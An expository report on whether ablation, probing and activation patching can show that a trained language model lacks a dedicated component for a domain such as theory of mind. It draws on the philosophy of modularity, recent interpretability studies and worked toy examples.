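# Can ablation and probing show that a trained network lacks a dedicated, domain-specific component?

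## The question, and the tools used to answer it

Ablation and probing are two methods for studying the inside of a trained neural network. In an ablation, a researcher switches off part of the network and measures which tasks the network then gets wrong. In probing, the researcher trains a small classifier to read a piece of information from the network's internal activity. Both methods can help determine whether some parts of a network serve a single domain, such as arithmetic, grammar or reasoning about other people's minds, or whether the same parts serve every domain. Several groups have used these methods to show that a specialised part exists, and others have used them to argue that a network has no such part, which is harder to show.

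Some language models can answer questions about what other people believe. Psychologists test this ability, known as theory of mind, with false-belief tasks. In a classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, without looking inside, believes it holds chocolate. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children on forty such tasks, which a research assistant wrote by hand so that the model could not have memorised them. Earlier models' ability was brittle. When Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often failed to account for the change.

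Someone might claim that such a model works out its answers by general reasoning and has no part dedicated to other minds. The evidence offered is usually either a general mechanism that already explains the answers, or an experiment in which removing parts of the model did not harm these answers more than its other abilities.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could support the claim. The paper traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers belief questions about short stories with two characters. The model tags each character, each object and each object's contents with a marker for order of appearance, and later uses the markers to fetch the right item from earlier in the text. Tagging and fetching would work equally well for a question about who owns which car, and Prakash and colleagues call the pattern "pervasive".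 Another step is more closely related to minds. If the story states that one character can watch the other, the model forms another marker for that relation and uses it to update what the watcher believes.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from brain imaging for an ablation study. They used contrasting sets of stimuli to find the units that respond most to theory-of-mind material, then removed those units from 11 language models and five vision-language models. Removing weakly responding units sometimes did more damage than removing the strongly responding ones. Removing units selected with mathematical material often hurt theory-of-mind performance more than removing those selected with theory-of-mind material. Jamaa and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the selection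 method, a more cautious conclusion than that the models lack a dedicated theory-of-mind component.

In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) concluded that the models they studied have no dedicated components for academic subjects such as biomedicine and the humanities. They examined 939,008 neurons in three models and found none for which a single subject group accounted for more than 60% of the neuron's activity. Removing the neurons most selective for a subject hurt performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others. The same procedure gave ratios from 37 to above 500 for languages and computer code.

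By contrast, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports largely separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning in six models. Removing the neurons that mattered most for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9% on average, and on tasks from other domains by 2.0%.

### Inside a transformer

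All these models are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Researchers call this list the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each block reads the stream and adds its own result to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the computation of layer $\ell$ as

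$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as the previous layer left it. The stream at any depth is therefore the input plus the sum of everything that earlier blocks have added. This makes removal experiments easy to carry out, since a researcher can delete one term of the sum and let the rest of the model run. Reading the result is harder, because every later block then receives an altered stream and may compute something different from what it normally would.

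The attention module moves information between tokens through several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then brings over information in proportion to the weights. The MLP works on each token separately. It has a wide hidden layer of MLP neurons, each of which produces a single number, its activation, and adds to the residual stream in proportion to it. Mistral-7B, a small model by current standards, has 458,752 of these neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers also study directions in the space of activations, which combine many neurons.

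In this report, a unit is the smallest part of a network that a given experiment can remove or measure, whether a neuron, a head, a whole block or a direction. A dedicated component is a set of units that contributes substantially to tasks in one domain and little to tasks in any other. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections proposed as the cause of a particular behaviour. A circuit need not be specialised, and Barez and colleagues warn that it may capture only part of the computation behind the behaviour.

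### Ablation, patching, attribution scores and probes

To ablate a unit, a researcher replaces its activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, then runs the rest of the network with that replacement. The resulting drop in performance on a task measures how much the network depended on the unit for that task.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies a unit's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. In one story used by Prakash and colleagues, the first character fills a container with beer, the second fills another with coffee, and the correct answer to the question is coffee. A companion story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so that the correct answer is tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the last token before the answer from the companion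 run into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by that depth the activation held the drink itself. When they copied it anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is correct for neither story, because at those layers the activation holds a pointer to the drink that came first. That drink is tea in the companion story and beer in the original. Zeroing the same activation might have made the answer wrong, but it would not have shown what the activation held.

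Patching neurons one at a time takes a separate run for each, which is slow when a model has hundreds of thousands. An attribution score estimates the result for all of them at once. Han and colleagues use pairs of problems such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and compute for each neuron $n$

$$\text{score}_n = (a_n^{\text{alt}} - a_n^{\text{orig}}) \times \frac{\partial\,(\text{logit difference})}{\partial a_n}$$

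Here $a_n$ is the neuron's activation on the alternative or the original problem, and the logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. The score assumes that the network responds linearly to changes in the neuron, which it does not, so Han and colleagues then ablated the neurons with the highest scores.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Armstrong and colleagues could predict a question's academic subject with above 85% accuracy from the same models in which they found no subject-selective neurons.

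### Where the question comes from

Long before language models existed, philosophers and psychologists argued about whether the human mind has specialised parts. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, traces the idea to Franz Joseph Gall. At the end of the eighteenth century, Gall proposed separate faculties for subjects such as music and mathematics, whereas an older tradition held that a single faculty of judgment deals with every subject.

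Jerry Fodor took up Gall's idea in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a mental system is a module in Fodor's sense if it has most of nine features to an appreciable degree. These include domain specificity (a restricted subject matter), little access to information elsewhere in the mind, a fixed neural architecture and a characteristic way of breaking down. Fodor thought that perception and language depend on modules and that reasoning does not, because almost anything a person knows can bear on what they should believe. Evolutionary psychologists later argued that reasoning also consists of specialised systems. Theory of mind became one of the disputed cases. Baron-Cohen argued for a mechanism that deals only with mental states, as did Scholl and Leslie.

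Much of the evidence for domain-specific components came from brain damage. Some patients can no longer recognise faces but are otherwise cognitively normal, and others selectively lose complex syntax. These losses could mean that each ability has its own machinery. But Butterfill (2007), in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, cautions that a module is usually only one of several possible explanations. This is true even of a double dissociation, in which each of two abilities can fail while the other survives. Brain imaging has also complicated some of the best-known cases. For example, a region that researchers once thought was dedicated to faces is also active for cars and birds.

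### What changes when the subject is a network

Neuropsychologists mostly have to work with the lesions that strokes, accidents and surgery produce. The damage is permanent, and the brain may reorganise around it. Han and colleagues mention people who had an entire hemisphere removed early in life to treat epilepsy and still developed close to normal cognition.

With a network, a researcher can choose the lesion, undo it and try another. Armstrong and colleagues recorded every MLP neuron in their three models and zeroed chosen sets during a run without changing the stored weights, so the network was intact for the next test. Han and colleagues tested 2,070 combinations of tasks, each time removing the top neurons for one task and measuring the model's performance on another.

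Researchers can access every unit in a network, but they cannot test every combination. Mistral-7B's 458,752 neurons form about 105 billion pairs, and a dedicated component might consist of hundreds of neurons whose effect shows only when all are removed together. Researchers therefore have to choose which sets to remove, and they may miss such a component.

In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) imagine placing two networks, each good at one task, side by side inside a larger one, with a simple mechanism that sends each input to the appropriate half. From outside, this looks like a single general system, so a model's ability to handle many tasks is no evidence that it handles them all in the same way. Chemla and Nefdt conclude that it is hard to argue for or against the existence of modules, in both networks and brains. Ablation helps somewhat, because removing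 one half would destroy one task and spare the other. But the researcher would first have to work out which units belong to which half, because the units in a trained model aren't labelled.

### Showing presence and showing absence

A researcher can show that a dedicated component exists by finding one set of units whose removal does substantial harm in one domain and little elsewhere. Showing that none exists requires establishing that no set of units behaves this way, including the sets nobody tried. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and they give this as one reason to examine a model's internals. Ablations have the same limitation, since they can confirm that a network has a dedicated component but not that it lacks one.

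In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), for example, three methods that search for neurons serving a single language all missed those for Chinese. A fourth method, which allowed a neuron to serve two or three languages, found them. Of the neurons it associated with Chinese, 93.3% were shared with one or two other languages, and more than half belonged to a group that serves Chinese and Japanese. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found strongly Chinese-selective neurons with a single-language method. Their comparison set had no Japanese, which may explain part of the difference, since a neuron for both languages would have looked like a neuron for Chinese alone.

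Theory of mind is a similar case. AlKhamissi and colleagues searched for a localised component using a very small set of stimuli and found no strong evidence of one. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set, with 100 new items for each condition, and found causal evidence for such a component. The paper also argues that the component shares mechanisms with the understanding of implied meaning in conversation, so whether it counts as dedicated to theory of mind depends on how the domain is defined.

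A failed search can be evidence that a component is absent, provided the method would probably have found one if it existed. Armstrong and colleagues have some evidence that their method would have, since the procedure that found no neurons for academic subjects did find neurons for Spanish, Chinese and code in the same models. But Spanish and Chinese text differ in almost every token, while questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so a component for biology, or for other minds, could be much harder to detect than one for Chinese.

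## Stating the claim of absence so that it can be tested

The claim "this model has no component dedicated to other minds" is too vague to test. To make it testable, a researcher has to specify what belongs to the domain, what kind of unit to remove, how many units a component may contain, how large and how selective the damage must be, and which inputs to measure it on.

Let $S$ be a set of at most $k$ units, and let $\Delta_D(S)$ be the accuracy that the model loses on tasks in domain $D$ when a researcher ablates $S$. Then $S$ is a dedicated component for $D$ if

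$$\Delta_D(S) \ge \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_E(S) \le \beta \ \text{ for every comparison domain } E$$

The claim of absence is that no set of at most $k$ units meets both conditions. For example, someone might claim that there is no set of up to 500 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose removal lowers accuracy by at least 20 points on false-belief stories and by at most 5 points each on arithmetic, grammar and questions about physical objects. The numbers are arbitrary, but another researcher could refute this claim by finding one such set.

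### What each choice changes

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Making sense of domain specificity*, define a domain as a subject matter, which includes both a collection of things and a way of construing them. Even if every creature with a heart also has kidneys, a mechanism for representing creatures with hearts has a different domain from one for representing creatures with kidneys. Test materials can also be construed in more than one way. A false-belief story is about a mind, but also about a representation that no longer matches the world. An out-of-date photograph is also such a representation, but it involves no mind. If the comparison tasks include no such photographs, a component for outdated representations will look like a component for minds.

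The domain can be broad or narrow. Margolis and Laurence argue that a mechanism for physical objects is no less domain-specific than a mechanism for tools, although physical objects far outnumber tools. Domain specificity depends on how many distinct subject matters the mechanism deals with. But the researcher should set the boundaries of the domain before seeing the results, because the component that Tsvilodub and colleagues found could count as dedicated to social communication but not to theory of mind.

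A claim of absence is too easy to refute if it doesn't limit the component's size. There are so many subsets of several hundred thousand neurons that someone could probably find one by trial and error whose ablation harms performance on the test questions in one domain but not the others, even in a network with no specialised organisation. A size limit makes this harder, and so does measuring the damage on questions that weren't used to choose the subset.

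The choice of thresholds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ alone can decide the answer. Han and colleagues measured average losses of 7.9% within the social domain and 2.0% outside it. Given these losses, the network has a dedicated component if $\alpha$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 3, but none if $\alpha$ is 20.

Finally, the model has to be able to do the tasks. If it answers at chance, ablation has no above-chance accuracy to remove, so every ablation will look harmless.

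### Which kinds of domain specificity an ablation can test

Psychologists and philosophers mean different things by a specialised part of the mind. Butterfill reports that Coltheart would define a module as a system that applies to one domain, that Carruthers denies that every module has a restricted domain, and that Scholl and Leslie consider a module's essential feature to be its isolation from information held elsewhere. An ablation is much more relevant to some of these ideas than to others.

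On one account, a mechanism is domain-specific if only a restricted kind of input activates it. A researcher can check this by recording the activity of the network's units on many inputs. Ablation is a poor test because removing a unit that responds only to stories about people might not change the network's answers.

Researchers also disagree about how to describe the inputs. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) proposes defining domains by the formal properties of representations instead of their meaning, because a brain system can select its inputs only by their form. A specialised mechanism may therefore also process material it did not evolve to handle, if that material has the right form. Likewise, a component that a network acquired for tracking beliefs could activate on other material, and removing it would then do some damage outside the domain. Setting $\beta$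 to zero would exclude such a component.

On a second account, a mechanism is domain-specific if it has a restricted function, meaning that it works in a way suited to one subject or produces output about one subject. Margolis and Laurence give the example of Cosmides and Tooby's proposed mechanism for detecting people who take benefits they are not entitled to. Its inputs could concern money, a place at a school or the use of someone's car, but its processing always concerns entitlement. Margolis and Laurence hold that restricted input, specialised processing and restricted output are each enough to make a mechanism domain-specific, though the clearest cases have all three.

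Ablation tests for restricted function fairly directly, because it measures which tasks depend on a unit. It does not show whether the unit computes in a special way. Margolis and Laurence describe a mechanism that applies an ordinary statistical procedure but receives only faces, and so produces only representations of faces. They count it as domain-specific. Removing it would harm only face recognition, as would removing a mechanism whose procedure was specific to faces.

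A mechanism can also be restricted to one operation without being restricted to one subject. Fodor's example was modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Margolis and Laurence call a mechanism for this rule functionally specific and domain-general, because it performs one operation on any content. The tagging and fetching that Prakash and colleagues traced in belief questions may be of this kind. An ablation can easily make such a mechanism look like a dedicated component. If only the theory-of-mind tasks in a test require the model to fetch an item from earlier in the text, removing the fetching mechanism will harm performance only on those tasks. The comparison tasks therefore need to require the same operations on different subjects.

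The third account is encapsulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system is encapsulated to the extent that it cannot use information stored elsewhere while it processes its inputs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Researchers can test for encapsulation by supplying relevant information and checking whether it makes a difference. Butterfill describes an experiment in which Cheng found that lost rats worked out where they were from the geometry of their surroundings alone, even though rats use other features for other purposes. Other researchers have challenged the finding, but the design shows that the test requires no lesion.

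In a transformer, a researcher could patch new information into the residual stream and see whether the suspected component's output changes. Every block can read what earlier blocks have written to the stream, but a block may use very little of that information. Barrett and Kurzban describe this possibility as wide access combined with narrow processing criteria.

A lesion tests two of the nine features on Fodor's list, dissociability and localisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a system dissociable if damage can disable it with little or no effect on other systems. It calls a system strongly localised if its circuitry is fairly limited in extent, though not necessarily in one place, and serves only that system. A dedicated component, as defined here, is close to a strongly localised system.

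Two specialised systems might share circuitry, and then neither would be strongly localised. Barrett and Kurzban warn against concluding that a system is non-modular just because it lacks one of Fodor's features. For the same reason, an ablation study that finds no dedicated component does not show that the network lacks specialised processing.

### Four claims of absence

Claims of absence differ in strength according to which sets of units they cover. From weakest to strongest, they are:

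1. No single neuron is selective for the domain.
2. No small set of neurons is selective when a researcher removes them together.
3. No direction or small subspace of the activations is selective.
4. No dedicated component exists under any decomposition of the network.

Each claim entails the ones above it. A single neuron is a set with one member, and zeroing a set of neurons is the same as removing the subspace spanned by their axes, if a subspace may extend over several layers. The reverse does not hold, so a survey that finds no selective neuron leaves the three stronger claims open, but finding one would refute all four.

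With enough computing power, researchers can test the single-neuron claim completely by ablating each neuron once per task. For sets of neurons, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test them all. Mistral-7B has about 16 quadrillion sets of three MLP neurons, and the number of sets of 100 has more than 400 digits. Researchers who rank neurons by some score and remove the top ones test only the sets selected by the ranking.

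There are infinitely many directions, though nearly parallel ones have similar effects. With two neurons, a researcher could try 180 directions one degree apart and miss very little. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 2,304 numbers for each token, and trying just ten values for each number would take $10^{2304}$ runs. Instead, a researcher can use an optimisation procedure that starts from some direction and adjusts it to make the damage more selective. This can find a selective direction, but if it fails, one may still exist.

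A finite search cannot rule out a dedicated component under every possible decomposition. A decomposition is a rule for dividing a network's activity into parts, which could extend over many layers, combine neurons in nonlinear ways or differ from one input to the next. There is no complete list of such rules, so a researcher who has tried many without success will always have others left to try.

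If every rule is allowed, the claim is also false for an uninteresting reason. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer, and suppose that a function $g(h)$ equals 1 when the input belongs to domain $D$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$h = g(h)\,h + \big(1 - g(h)\big)\,h$$

divides the activations into two parts. Removing the first part wipes out the whole layer on inputs from $D$ and changes nothing on any other input. By the measure of damage, this part is perfectly dedicated to $D$. But it exists in any network whose activations reveal which domain an input belongs to, and it shows nothing about how the network solves the tasks. The probes that Armstrong and colleagues trained come close to such a function, even in the models where they found no subject-selective neurons.

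A claim of absence has to specify the decompositions it covers, such as sets of up to 500 neurons or subspaces of up to ten dimensions in one layer.

### Two domains in two neurons

A network with only two relevant neurons is enough to show how a selective direction can exist when no set of neurons is selective. Suppose that the network stores the signal for domain $D$ along the direction $(1, 1)$ and the signal for domain $E$ along $(1, -1)$. If the signals have strengths $d$ and $e$, the neurons' activations are

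$$n_1 = d + e, \qquad n_2 = d - e$$

and later layers can recover the signals as $d = (n_1 + n_2)/2$ and $e = (n_1 - n_2)/2$. Now take one question from $D$ with $d = 4$ and $e = 0$, and one from $E$ with $d = 0$ and $e = 4$.

| Intervention | Activations, question from D | D signal left | Activations, question from E | E signal left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4) | 4 | (4, −4) | 4 |
| Zero the first neuron | (0, 4) | 2 | (0, −4) | 2 |
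| Zero the second neuron | (4, 0) | 2 | (4, 0) | 2 |
| Zero both neurons | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Remove the direction (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | (4, −4) | 4 |

Zeroing either neuron halves both signals, and zeroing both neurons erases both signals. These are the only sets of neurons to test, so a researcher could correctly report that no set of neurons is selective. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network has no dedicated component, because subtracting the part of the activations that lies along the direction $(1, 1)$ erases $D$ and leaves $E$ intact.

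Besides weakening the signals, zeroing the first neuron makes the question from $D$ give $e = (0 - 4)/2 = -2$, so later layers receive an $E$ signal that was not there before. Zeroing the second neuron also makes the two questions produce identical activations, so later layers cannot distinguish them.

Removing a direction at an angle $\theta$ to a signal removes a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of that signal. Zeroing the first neuron removes the direction $(1, 0)$, which lies at 45 degrees to both signals, so each loses half.

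The example is an easy case because the two signals are at right angles. A network can also store more signals than it has neurons, and their directions then have to overlap, which is called superposition. For example, three signals in two neurons could lie at 120 degrees to one another. Removing the direction of one signal would erase it and also remove $\cos^2 120° = 1/4$ of each of the other two. The network would have a separate direction for each domain, yet no ablation could remove one signal without harming the others. A test that allows no damage outside the domain would miss every component stored in this way.

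### Large units and small units in real models

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows how much the kind of unit matters in practice. Li and Subramani studied five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with up to four billion parameters, on six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, choosing which of two names completes a sentence, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and answering two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard.

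For each task, Li and Subramani took 1,000 examples and gave every unit an attribution score on each one. The top 10% of units formed that example's circuit, and the units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits formed the task's circuit. The researchers then set the units in the task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They ran this procedure once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000 per model). They also used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

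To measure selectivity, they compared the damage that a task suffers from the removal of its own circuit with the average damage from removing the other five:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A(S_A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A(S_B)$$

where $S_A$ is the circuit for task $A$. A gap near zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than any other task's circuit does.

| Units | Attribution method | Median share of an example's circuit covered by the task's circuit | Average specificity gap, in points of accuracy |
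|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

When the units are heads and blocks, the model uses much the same circuit on every example of a task, but also on the other tasks. When the units are neurons, the circuits are far more selective, but very little of each example's circuit recurs across examples of the task. The pattern remained when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their average instead of zero. Someone who tested only heads and blocks with EAP-IG might have concluded that these models have no task-specific components, but would have concluded the opposite from testing neurons.

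The gap of 0.7 points is weaker evidence of absence than it looks. At this setting, the EAP-IG circuit for addition in Gemma 2 2B consists entirely of MLP blocks, about 24 of the model's 26. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks should ruin performance on almost any task, whether or not some smaller part is dedicated to addition. The 5.4-point average for RelP combines gaps above 13 points in both Gemma models with gaps close to zero in the other three.

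Even the large units showed some selectivity. Li and Subramani separated the units found only in one task's circuit from those shared with another task's, this time keeping only units that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the units exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For each of the remaining tasks, removing its exclusive units reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

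The neuron results do not show dedicated components as defined here. The specificity gap compares how much removing different circuits damages one task, whereas removing a dedicated component must do little damage to any other task. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and reduced accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks by 55% to 72%. Removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26% to 31% on average. The difference is clear, but these circuits would fail the definition with $\beta$ set at 5 points.

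Li and Subramani offer superposition as one possible reason for the contrast between large and small units. If two tasks rely on different features within the same MLP block, their circuits will share that block. To look for such features, they repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the residual stream using a large set of directions, few of which are active at once. The resulting circuits were about as selective as those made of neurons, with an average gap of 28.3% of baseline accuracy, compared with 29.7% for the neuron circuits. They contained 226 directions on average, while the neuron circuits contained 2,242 neurons. A limit of 500 units would therefore admit the average circuit if the units were directions but exclude it if they were neurons.

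Depending on the layer, the autoencoder left between 6% and 53% of the variance in the residual stream unexplained, and Li and Subramani held that remainder fixed during the ablations. None of the ablations would have removed a component stored there.

The sentence-completion task shows that a circuit can omit what matters for the task. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani removed the 256 autoencoder directions that recurred in at least half of the examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed each example's own top-scoring directions, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, leaving it with less than a hundred-thousandth of its earlier probability. They concluded that the recurring directions represent the sentence template, while the directions that pick out the name vary from example to example. A researcher who removed only the recurring directions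 could easily have taken the unchanged accuracy as evidence that no component matters for the task.

### When one task has several mechanisms

One possible reason for the low recurrence is that a model does not solve every example of a task in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by writing 32 variants of four tasks and comparing the circuits they obtained. The tasks were choosing the right name to complete a sentence, recalling which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants changed the wording, complexity or subject of a task but kept the task itself the same. The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

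Rai and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness, which is the fraction of the model's preference for the correct answer that remains when the rest of the network receives activations from a different prompt. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, even though someone designing a test would consider both the same task.

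In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. Rai and colleagues treat only the 7 as strong evidence of different mechanisms. In the 86 pairs, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. So the experiment shows that a task label can cover different mechanisms, but not how often it does.

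Mixing tasks can also hide the differences between them. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither explained the other task. When Rai and colleagues ran the same procedure on an equal mixture of the two tasks, they got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. This resembles the pair of side-by-side networks that Chemla and Nefdt imagined. Someone who started from a mixed set of questions could mistake such a circuit for a domain-general mechanism.

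Variation within a task can also make a component look unimportant. Suppose a component handles only false-belief stories in which someone leaves the room, and these make up a tenth of the test. Removing it could make the model fail every one of these stories but lower accuracy on the whole test by only 10 points, below the 20-point threshold in the example at the start of this section. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the damage for each variant separately, if they know the variants in advance.

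When the variants are not known, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by their attribution scores before looking for circuits. Their method placed the two variants in different groups in all 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred. In 4 of these pairs, the circuits from the groups clearly worked on different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than a random division of the examples. They also set the number of groups equal to the number of variants, which a researcher with an unfamiliar task would not know.

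## What ablation and patching show about necessity and sufficiency

A dedicated component is defined by the damage that removing its units causes, so the definition tests whether those units are necessary. Researchers can also test whether units are sufficient by removing everything else and measuring what the model can still do. A unit can pass one test and fail the other, or fail both while still contributing to every answer the model gives.

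### Two formulas and two routes

Let $M$ be the model's average performance on a task. Barez and colleagues define

$$\text{Necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{intact})}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency}(S) = \frac{M(\text{only } S)}{M(\text{intact})}$$

"Without $S$" means that the researcher replaces the activations of the units in $S$ with reference activations, such as zeros or averages, that carry no information about the current input. "Only $S$" means that the researcher does this to all the units outside $S$ instead.

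On a four-option test, a model that has lost the ability completely still gets about 25% right. If its intact accuracy was 80%, necessity cannot rise above $1 - 25/80 = 0.69$, so it is better to subtract chance performance from every $M$ first. When testing sufficiency, setting all but 500 of a model's neurons to zero leaves it unable to produce a sentence, so almost any small set will look insufficient. Researchers therefore often give the other units activations from a similar prompt with a different answer, as Rai and colleagues did when they measured faithfulness.

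A hypothetical network answers questions about beliefs by adding up support for the correct answer. A general route adds 3 and a specialised route adds 2, for a score of 5. The network answers correctly if this score exceeds a threshold, which represents the support for the highest-scoring wrong answer.

If $M$ is the score, the specialised route has a necessity of $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$ and a sufficiency of $2/5 = 0.4$. The two numbers agree because the routes simply add up. If $M$ is accuracy, the result depends on the threshold:

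| Threshold | Without the specialised route (score 3) | Without the general route (score 2) | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Correct | Correct | Neither | Both |
| 2.5 | Correct | Wrong | General route | General route |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Both | Neither |

At a threshold of 1.5, removing the specialised route lowers the score from 5 to 3 but leaves accuracy unchanged. At a threshold of 2.5, the specialised route is neither necessary nor sufficient, even though it supplies two-fifths of the score.

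Real questions vary in difficulty, so their thresholds differ. If the thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 5, removing the specialised route would lower accuracy from 100% to 60%. If every threshold were below 3, accuracy would not change. Researchers who want to claim that a component is absent should therefore report a continuous measure, such as the logit difference, alongside accuracy, and include questions that the intact model only just gets right.

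Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe these cases as logic gates. Two units form an OR gate if either is enough, as at a threshold of 1.5, and an AND gate if the network needs both, as at 4. They form an ADDER gate if their effects sum, as the two routes do in the score. Chen and colleagues compare two ways of finding such units. In noising, the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and replaces activations with ones from a corrupted prompt. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores normal activations. The paper proves that both methods recover ADDER gates completely, but only noising completely recovers AND gates and only denoising completely recovers OR gates.

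Ablation is a form of noising, so it can miss inputs to an OR gate. Chen and colleagues report that attribution scores do even worse. When both inputs to an OR gate are on, a small change to one does not alter the output, so a score based on the slope at that point misses both. In the language models they examined, OR gates typically connected several backup paths for one function, while AND gates connected paths for different functions that the task required.

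In ESM2-8M, a small transformer trained on protein sequences, two attention heads form something close to an AND gate. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, studied how the model predicts that a protein begins with the amino acid methionine. They kept only selected heads active and counted how often the model still made this prediction. It did so for 5% of sequences with only a last-layer head active, 50% with only a first-layer head, and 100% with both. When Jedryszek and Crook computed the two heads' outputs separately and added them, the model made the prediction for only 15% of sequences. The early head helps to build the query that the late head uses to find information, so the late head does little without it.

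The same experiment shows that a sufficiency test can overlook parts of the network that limit where a behavior occurs. The isolated circuit was enough to predict methionine at the start of the protein, but it also predicted methionine 41% of the time at positions inside the protein, where the full model never did. The removed parts had been supplying competing predictions at those positions.

### Choosing a replacement activation

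A researcher who ablates a unit has to replace its output with something, because later layers still take that output as input. The three usual methods are zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, mean ablation, which uses the unit's average, and resample ablation, which uses its value on another input. For mean ablation, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. For resample ablation, the researcher can draw the other input at random or choose a counterpart to the current one. A fourth method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that least harms the model's performance.

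*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, writes the optimal constant for a unit $u$ as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathcal{L}(u = a)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the task when the unit outputs $a$ on every input. The search starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent.

Li and Subramani point out that zero is an arbitrary value for an ablated unit, because it isn't inherently neutral. If a neuron's activation normally lies between 4 and 6, later layers never receive a zero from it in ordinary use. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing a unit can exaggerate its importance. All components share the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can disturb a later one that does matter. In that paper's experiments, a reduced model had to keep more components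 to perform well when the outputs of the others were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages.

The other methods can also create unnatural states. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half of inputs and 10 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 5, a value it never takes. Resampling gives each unit a value it does take, but if the values come from different inputs, one head may carry information about a story set in a kitchen and another about a story set in a school. An optimal constant is chosen only to keep the loss low, so it may lie outside the unit's normal range.

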